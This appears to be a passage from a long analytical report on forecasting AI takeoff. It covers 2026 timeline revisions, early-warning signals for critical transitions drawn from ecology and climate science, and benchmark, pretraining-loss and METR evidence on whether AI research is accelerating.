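Both dates moved later during 2025, then about two years earlier over roughly eight months. Changes in both directions are not a bad sign in themselves, because forecasters who could tell which way they would revise next should already have made the revision.

The size of the changes is more worrying. In August, Lifland and colleagues said they felt somewhat more confident, partly because the AI Futures Model's three prediction methods gave similar dates.

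Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated from the report that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They concluded that the model had been wrong, although one surprise at those odds could be bad luck, and started looking for the reason. The agreement between their three methods had been weak evidence that their forecast was right, perhaps because one person's judgments went into all three.

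All of the forecasters now expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano and Erdil, published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* in the same week, on 13 November. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it had advanced in mathematics. Christiano predicted even shorter timelines that month.

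Some people thought these revisions went too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether an automated researcher would quickly lead to AI that outdoes experts in everything. People with long timelines mostly doubt that second step, because it may require data from other fields, which is slow to collect. This is a good objection to the forecast for white-collar work, but it doesn't affect the one for AI research.

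Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people were revising their forecasts months late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were moving. If he is right, the approach to transformative AI was more predictable than the sudden revisions suggest, and forecasters had not believed the companies' accounts.

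### How the forecasts fit together

A small error in a growth rate can move the predicted date of a threshold by more than a year, even when a one-year forecast looks accurate. In April, for example, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought full coding automation would need from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

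AI had an 80% horizon of about three hours in April. If a working year is 2,000 hours and growth is simply exponential, the wait would be:

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 11.0 | 60 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 11.0 | 44 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 9.4 | 38 months |

His actual dates were earlier because he expects growth to be faster than exponential. In the table, the new doubling time brings the date forward by 16 months. Over one year, the old rate would multiply the horizon by 4.5 and the new one by 8, so a forecaster who used the wrong rate would be off by less than a factor of two.

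The new target brings the date forward by another six months. No benchmark forecast could have tested it, because Kokotajlo changed his view of what a given horizon means, not of how fast the horizon was growing. A researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research made a similar correction in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check programming tasks as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long. If the horizon doubles every four months, that error equals about nine months of progress.

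Forecasters' short-range accuracy is also little help in choosing between their long-range forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had no clear relationship to how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of who does well, but describes extending such methods to distant questions as an open problem.

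Longer lead times explain only part of the difference. Most benchmark forecasts looked about one year ahead, and most threshold forecasts looked several years ahead. But in August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was only 15 months away, and his median for a superhuman AI researcher was a little over two years away. The second median moved by about a year in less than three months.

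The forecasters also disagreed about the present. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simple way to estimate when AI will automate coding. If AI makes programmers *u* times as productive today, and the gain *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then AI will reach the productivity gain that full automation requires, *U*, after

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

months. Kokotajlo's estimates were a twofold gain today, a doubling time of five months and a twentyfold gain at full automation, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which would give September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on a METR study of programmers, was 1.04, which would give spring 2030. These dates are more than two and a half years apart, although the growth rate and the target are the same. The evidence that could narrow the range was mostly inside the AI companies,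 which helps to explain why one report from inside Anthropic moved so many forecasts in November.

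## Whether statistical early-warning signals would precede takeoff

Forecasters disagree about how much AI already speeds up research, so a warning sign that doesn't depend on knowing this would be useful. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such signs in lakes, forests and ocean currents, which can change abruptly after seeming stable for long periods. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued that very different systems show similar statistical symptoms before a sudden shift. If takeoff is such a shift, an outsider might be able to detect its approach from fluctuations in AI progress without understanding the causes.

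### Why systems slow down before they tip

A critical transition is an abrupt shift from one stable state to another when a slowly changing condition passes a threshold. A shallow lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser builds up in it, then quickly turn murky as algae take over. Removing a little fertiliser won't make the water clear again, because the murky state is stable too.

The lake behaves like a ball in a bowl. Small shocks push the ball up the side, and it rolls back. As the lake approaches its threshold, the bowl gets shallower and the ball takes longer to return, an effect called critical slowing down. Scheffer and colleagues explain that the recovery rate typically starts to fall far from the threshold and reaches zero at the threshold.

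Researchers can rarely shock a whole lake to time its recovery, but natural shocks leave traces in ordinary records. Let *x* be the system's distance from its stable state, λ its recovery rate and σ the strength of the random shocks:

d*x*/d*t* = −λ*x* + σ × noise

If λ and σ stay constant, the variance of *x* is σ²/2λ, and the correlation between observations a time Δ*t* apart is *e*^(−λΔ*t*). With σ and Δ*t* both equal to 1, this gives:

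| Recovery rate λ | Recovery time 1/λ | Variance | Correlation between successive observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.90 |

Variance rises because the effects of old shocks pile up before they fade, and correlation rises because the system has had little time to change since the last observation.

Both symptoms take a lot of data to detect. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, derived formulas for how long the record must be. For the tenfold fall in the table, it must be about 100 times as long as the original recovery time before an analyst can be reasonably sure that the variance has risen.

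### Lakes and stock markets

The best evidence for early-warning signals comes from a whole-lake experiment in Wisconsin that Stephen Carpenter and colleagues published in 2011. They added predatory fish over three years to destabilise the food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Variance and correlation both rose, according to a 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. But the researchers knew which threshold they were pushing the lake towards, and they pushed it slowly.

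The signals do much worse in records not designed to show them. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined plant and animal plankton in each of nine lakes, which gave 18 cases. Only four looked like critical transitions, although several others had changed abruptly. They then tested the signals on 44 data series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that didn't.

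The best method classified 59% of the monthly series and 71% of the yearly ones correctly, and neither result was clearly better than chance. A standard older method was right on only 29% of the yearly series. These results overstate how well the signals work, because O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the data processing that worked best on the lakes with transitions.

They also tested a machine-learning model. One version caught 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also raised an alarm for 80% of the other series. Since 44 series were approaching a transition and 242 were not, only about 17% of its alarms would be right, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm for every series. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) notes that machine learning can detect tipping points in artificial data, but that researchers have rarely tested it on real data.

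Financial crashes don't seem to be critical transitions, although they look like them. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) analysed 115 years of daily data from the Dow Jones index. Variance rose before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, but correlation didn't. A possible explanation from the formulas above is that stronger shocks raise the variance even if the recovery rate stays the same, but don't affect the correlation. Guttal and colleagues concluded that the market had probably been far from a tipping point and that growing turbulence had caused the crashes.

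Rising variance could still be a useful warning, whatever its cause. Guttal and colleagues found 16 strong signals, of which nine came before a crash or a smaller crisis and seven were false alarms. The warning time ranged from three months to about five years, so even a correct signal would have been little help to investors deciding when to sell.

Tu, D'Odorico and Suweis (2020), in *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse*, found the same pattern in cryptocurrency prices, with rising variability but no rise in correlation. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* offers more encouraging evidence. It describes European stock markets switching rapidly between moving together and moving apart before major shifts, although it identifies this pattern in hindsight.

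Newer work on living systems hasn't strengthened the case for the method. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings of honey bee colony collapse* (November 2026) reports that negative result from a test on beehives. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data that rarely detected thresholds of any kind, so many ecosystems may have no tipping point to warn of.

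### A date for the Atlantic

The most ambitious use of these signals concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Scientists have monitored it directly only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen inferred its strength from sea surface temperatures going back to 1870. They found that variance and correlation had both been above their normal range since about 1970.

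Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen then estimated when the circulation would collapse. In the standard model of a critical transition, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line if conditions change steadily, so extending that line to zero gives a date for the transition. Using a more refined version of this method, they estimated 2065, with a 95% range from 2037 to 2109. Correcting the temperatures for global warming in a different way moved the date to 2123.

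Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the same method to other temperature records and measures of the circulation. The predicted tipping dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700, and some were infinite, meaning no collapse. This was partly because early measurements were sparse, and the methods researchers had used to fill the gaps created artificial trends in the variance.

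Ben-Yami and colleagues also tried the method on simulated data from a system that couldn't tip, and it still gave a date for tipping every time. This is a serious flaw, because the method assumes that a collapse is coming and only estimates when. They still defend looking for critical slowing down itself, which requires fewer assumptions, and think there is significant evidence that the circulation has become less stable.

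Even if the signals are real, they may take too long to detect. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years' warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

Some researchers have therefore turned to warning signs specific to how this system works. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) found that the classical signals depended on which stretch of the simulation was analysed, and proposed tracking how the currents move fresh water instead. In a newer simulation, reported in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. The debate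 isn't over, since *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* points to recently discovered mechanisms that should stabilise the circulation.

The equivalent for AI would be to measure the feedback loop directly, for example by estimating how much AI speeds up AI research. That requires the inside knowledge that general statistical signals were supposed to make unnecessary.

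### Why shifts come without warning

Critical slowing down (slower recovery from small disturbances) only precedes shifts in which a system's current state becomes less stable. A single large shock can push a system out of a state that is as stable as ever. A system can also tip because conditions change faster than it can adjust, even if its stable state never disappears. Neither kind of shift has to come with the usual warning. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that systems can also slow down when no abrupt shift is coming.

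The signal can also be missing when a system does lose stability. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that in fairly simple models of animal populations, the usual signals may not appear before a collapse. Whether they appear depends on which quantity the observer measures, and people often learn which one they should have measured only after the collapse. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no critical transitions.

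Many apparent successes may be less impressive than they look because of how researchers chose them. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so that any collapse happened purely by chance. In the data from just before 266 such collapses, variance and correlation had risen unusually often, as if the populations had been approaching a threshold. A population that dies out by chance must first have had a run of bad luck, and such a run looks much like slow recovery.

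They compare this mistake to a 1968 criminal case in California. The prosecution argued that a randomly chosen person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match it. Similarly, a chance collapse that looks like a critical transition may be rare, but researchers who search long records for collapses will find the rare ones.

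This weakens some of the evidence that Scheffer and colleagues relied on, including eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past that all followed a rise in correlation. It doesn't affect the Wisconsin experiment, because Carpenter's team chose the lake before it changed. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings found that the usual statistics could be unreliable even when a system was approaching a threshold.

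Fast change is a further problem because the signals depend on the system staying close to its stable state while conditions slowly change, as Lohmann (2026) explains in *Predicting tipping points*. He simulated a system whose conditions crossed the threshold fairly quickly, and clear warning signs appeared only long after it was too late. He still sees a place for early-warning signals as one of several lines of evidence, but doubts that anyone can yet predict large climate shifts usefully. This is partly because there are no earlier cases of human-made climate tipping on which to test the methods, a problem that also applies to takeoff.

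### Whether takeoff is this kind of event

Takeoff resembles a critical transition in some ways. It would come from a feedback loop, and it might begin when a gradually changing quantity, such as the share of research that AI does, passes a threshold. Unlike a lake, though, AI doesn't start from a stable state, because it keeps improving. The closest equivalent is a steady rate of growth, so an analyst would have to measure how quickly growth returns to its trend after a shock such as a chip shortage.

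The growth model in which AI software reaches a level *S* = *R*^*r* after total research *R* can illustrate this. Suppose that people and AI do the research together:

d*R*/d*t* = *H*^(1−*f*) × *S*^*f*

Here *H* is human research effort, which grows at a steady rate *n*, and *f* is AI's share of the research. As long as *f* is below 1/*r*, growth in *S* settles at a trend of

(1 − *f*)*n* / (1/*r* − *f*)

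and returns to that trend at a rate of (1 − *f*)*n* after a shock. If *n* is 4% a year, this gives:

| AI's share *f* | Trend growth if *r* = 1.2 | Trend growth if *r* = 0.8 | Recovery time in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 25 years |
| 0.4 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 42 years |
| 0.7 | 9.0% | 2.2% | 83 years |
| 0.8 | 24% | 1.8% | 125 years |

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast, and they leave out any immediate boost when AI starts to help. If *r* is 1.2, steady growth becomes impossible once AI does more than about 83% of the research, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.8, this never happens, no matter how much of the research AI does. Recovery slows by exactly the same amount in both cases, so a slower recovery would show that AI was doing more of the research, but not whether a takeoff was possible. Trend growth distinguishes the two cases, because it rises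 when *r* is 1.2 and falls when *r* is 0.8.

Recovery also takes a finite time at the threshold, 150 years if *r* is 1.2, whereas in a lake it would slow to a halt. Stronger feedback weakens the pull back towards the trend but speeds everything up, and the two effects partly cancel out.

In any case, nobody could measure the slower recovery in time. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formulas imply that detecting a rise in recovery time from 25 to 83 years would take roughly 900 years of data using correlation, or 1,800 using variance. AI companies move much faster than this example, and their total research effort has roughly tripled every year. If human research effort grew at that rate, recovery would take 11 months at first and three years once AI did 70% of the work. Detecting that change would still take 34 to 64 years of data.

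Rising growth is a much more usable sign, but it appears with a delay. Suppose AI's share jumped from zero to 0.7 without immediately changing the pace of progress. At the faster setting, growth would take about three years to get halfway to its new trend. If AI's share kept rising over that time, measured growth would fall further behind the trend, making the situation look calmer than it was.

Growth can also rise because companies are adding researchers faster. In the model, doubling *n* doubles trend growth, even if AI does none of the research. An analyst who knows how quickly the number of researchers is growing can correct for this. With *r* at 1.2, trend growth is 1.2 times *n* when people do all the research and 2.25 times *n* when AI does 70% of it. The most informative measure is therefore the ratio of AI's rate of improvement to the growth rate of human research effort, but outsiders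 have only rough estimates of both rates.

### Curves that name a date

Some people have gone further and used accelerating growth to predict a date. They fit a curve of the form

*N* = *C* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*a*

which becomes infinite at time *t*₀. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Along such a curve, the growth rate is *a*/(*t*₀ − *t*), so it keeps rising as the date gets closer. The feedback model produces a curve of this kind when AI does all the research and *r* is above 1.

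The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to about two thousand years of world population in 1960. Their best fit had *C* at 179 billion, *a* at 0.99 and *t*₀ at 2026.87, with a margin of about five and a half years. They named their paper after the resulting doomsday, Friday 13 November 2026. The date passed quietly. Set against United Nations estimates, their formula did as follows:

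| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 |

The formula forecast the level of world population fairly well for forty years, even though its doomsday date was absurd. In 1975 the population was higher than the formula predicted, so doomsday would have seemed to be coming early. But the growth rate had already peaked in the late 1960s, at about 2% a year, as families in more and more countries chose to have fewer children. Anyone who only compared the population with the formula would have missed the slowdown in growth.

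In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted similar curves to population, world economic output and stock prices. They found the data compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970 and suggested that the world had already begun its transition to a new regime. Their forecast is hard to refute because both faster and slower growth can be taken as support for it.

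The predicted date is still decades away, but population has moved further from the curve. With *a* equal to 1, a curve heading for 2052 would have population growing at almost 4% a year in 2026, but it is growing at less than 1%. World output hasn't accelerated since the 1960s either. It could still accelerate if AI replaced the extra people the old feedback loop depended on, but the historical curve is not evidence that AI will do this.

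These fits have the same weakness as the dates for the Atlantic collapse. A curve that must become infinite at some date will produce a date whether or not anything is going to happen. Such a curve, fitted to AI benchmark scores, could match several years of data closely even if a shortage of computing power were about to slow progress, just as von Foerster's curve matched the population of 1975.

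## What benchmarks and laboratory data show about acceleration

For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers tested eight curves, including a straight line, which was the simplest, and a curve that becomes infinite at a set date. Most of the other six bent upwards. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted later results, mainly those of the following six months, then added one data point and repeated the process. A flexible curve can always be made to fit the past, so predicting unseen data is a harder test.

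One analysis used four measures of AI capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code. Progress on the first three had clearly sped up since 2023. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for the older kind of model. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep.

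WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies haven't trained their models much for such conditions. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

On the logarithmic scale, a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models, which raises growth from 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold. METR had mentioned a possible speed-up in its original report, but with only six data points as evidence.

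Epoch AI couldn't determine the shape of the acceleration, because several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well. Suppose a measure follows

*y* = *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*)

and becomes infinite four years from now. Over the next six months, it gains only 14% more than a straight line with the same slope today. Over two years, it gains twice as much. A test based on six-month forecasts can therefore barely distinguish steady progress from a runaway process that is still four years from its end.

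The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models by trial and reward. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* adds that modelling assumptions determine the units. On a typical scale, going from a 50% to a 73% chance of success counts as the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%. If several measures share such assumptions and use similar tasks, those shared choices could make them all show the same misleading acceleration.

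### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it needs no tasks. It can't fall forever, since text is never perfectly predictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, which convert to perplexity as follows if OpenAI used natural logarithms:

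| | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

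The factor of seven depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as four to ten. The factor also depends on the years before the break, when the loss didn't fall steadily. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out at most about a year apart. The pace in 2026 is at most about twice as fast as it was between those two models.

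The break would look much less dramatic without the long plateau before it, and there is an ordinary explanation for the plateau. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train successfully at larger scale, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

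If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI systems are finding the improvements, the loss should keep falling quickly or fall even faster. Both explanations fit the data since February, and both could be partly true.

A change in training data could also have contributed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They judged their models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text, the measure in OpenAI's chart, isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different data. A model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it has improved less at everything else.

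Mowshowitz mentions two other doubts. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

### Why the capability indexes don't show the same break

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offer a possible explanation. A model's score on the indexes depends both on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses a long series of output, as when it reasons before answering. OpenAI's progress has come from different mixtures of the two over time.

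This would explain why scores kept rising between 2023 and 2025 while the loss hardly changed. It would also mean that gains from the other source probably slowed when pretraining sped up in 2026, because otherwise the indexes would have accelerated too.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much models that anyone can download improve at the same loss. Among reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, someone who tracked only their loss would miss about half of their progress.

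Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't comparable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

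Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't reveal what the next model could do. Yudkowsky commented on the chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI has now predicted "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but that phrase is too vague to make the prediction much of a test.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

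METR had much better evidence for its investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The company gave it internal data on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, and let it interview staff. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

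Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. If computing power and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and only algorithms have sped up, they must be improving three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Somewhat broader assumptions give a range of four to nine times, which Cotra raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

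This calculation greatly magnifies any error in the starting figure. Under the same equal-shares assumptions, overall progress 1.3 times as fast as before implies 2.6 times as much labour, while progress three times as fast implies 25 times as much. METR's range is therefore compatible both with AI being a useful assistant and with AI doing nearly all the work.

Outsiders also can't check why METR gives AI most of the credit, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The remaining evidence centres on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose about 1.9 times as fast as before.

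People who have studied that index disagree about what it shows. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and no other change in pace, but the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope is also 1.63 times as steep afterwards. This would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's.

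A more serious objection comes from nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. The speedup in the overall frontier that year came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when one is visible even in public scores. Each company seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two, and then continued along a roughly straight line.

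nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, namely the adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody attributed the 2024 break to AI agents doing research, because agents weren't good enough then. This is the best alternative explanation that outsiders have proposed. It doesn't refute METR, which had other evidence, but public data alone can't show that METR is right.

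Time would help to settle the dispute, but slowly. The index now rises by about 29 points a year by dprkay's reading, and it should continue at roughly that rate on nostalgebraist's account. If feedback instead steadily doubled the rate over the next year, the two paths would still be less than one point apart after three months. The gap would take almost five months to exceed 1.7 points, which is about the difference dprkay thinks there was between the scores of two versions of the same Anthropic model. After a year the gap would be about 13 points and easy to see, but a fast takeoff might be over by then.

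Davidson argues that the cause of the speed-up matters less than it seems, because either explanation means that some part of the feedback loop is stronger than he had believed. If AI labour produced the speed-up, better models supply much more useful labour than he had thought, and a shortage of computing power hasn't yet cancelled out the gain. If AI labour didn't produce it, ordinary research must have yielded more progress than expected. But the cause still affects future progress, because a one-off gain from a new training method can run out even if AI labour keeps growing.

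### Research work and discoveries

OpenAI has tried to measure AI's contribution to research more directly. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks from staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate was 46% in October, compared with 23% in March. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

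These figures imply a time horizon of about two to four hours on real research, whereas METR had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours on its own tasks were unreliable. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI noted that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. The success rate may understate the improvement since March, because researchers probably give agents harder tasks as they trust them more.

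Older ways of measuring AI's usefulness have become less reliable. METR used to decide at random, for each task, whether developers could use AI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers then refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured their output. The raw results therefore probably understated the benefit.

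Counting code is easier, but it isn't clear how much the extra code is worth. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a METR research note that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive, an estimate that depends heavily on the economic model used. METR found in another note that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

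In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. Such records have no maximum score, and anyone can count them, but they include a discovery only when somebody publishes it. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October, less than eight weeks after the METR study, so a count ending in August would have missed them all. AI companies also have good reasons to keep their most valuable algorithmic discoveries secret, and those discoveries would matter most to a takeoff.

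### Why measurements get worse as AI improves

METR can measure time horizons only as far as its tasks allow, and in February 2026 even its expanded task set was almost saturated. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the set included only 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

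Longer tasks are expensive to use in benchmarks because someone has to time people doing them. At $100 an hour, timing three people on an eight-hour task costs $2,400. Timing them on a 500-hour task costs $150,000 and takes about three months of full-time work. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% in those three months. METR can estimate the human times instead, but this makes the results less certain.

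The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At a four-month doubling time, an error of that size equals almost five months of progress in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also bias the trend.

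Automated tests also miss abilities that AI would need to run a research programme. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, who works on these tests, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. If judgement is the last obstacle to automated research, the most important change may be especially hard to measure.

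The strongest models may not appear in public data. METR's regular time-horizon updates cover public models, often some time after release, and skip some of them. Meanwhile, companies can use a stronger internal model to work on its successor. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says companies can run their models with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers can.

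Using a measure to regulate AI could also make the measure less informative. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree not to train models below certain levels of loss until they can monitor them better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but show how a company could cheat. For example, a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite loss, which would keep it within the limit. Even an honest company could keep discovering better training methods without using them. Its published loss would then stay flat while the company became able to make a sudden jump in capability, and outsiders would not see that potential growing.

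### Who would see a takeoff

The staff of an AI company would probably notice a takeoff within weeks, because they see new models' scores and how much work the models do. Outsiders would notice later. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, but it published that estimate 13 months later, in November 2026. Anthropic had released some information sooner, including an estimate about six weeks before METR's report that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. In *AI 2027*, the whole progression from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, roughly as long as the delay before METR's estimate.

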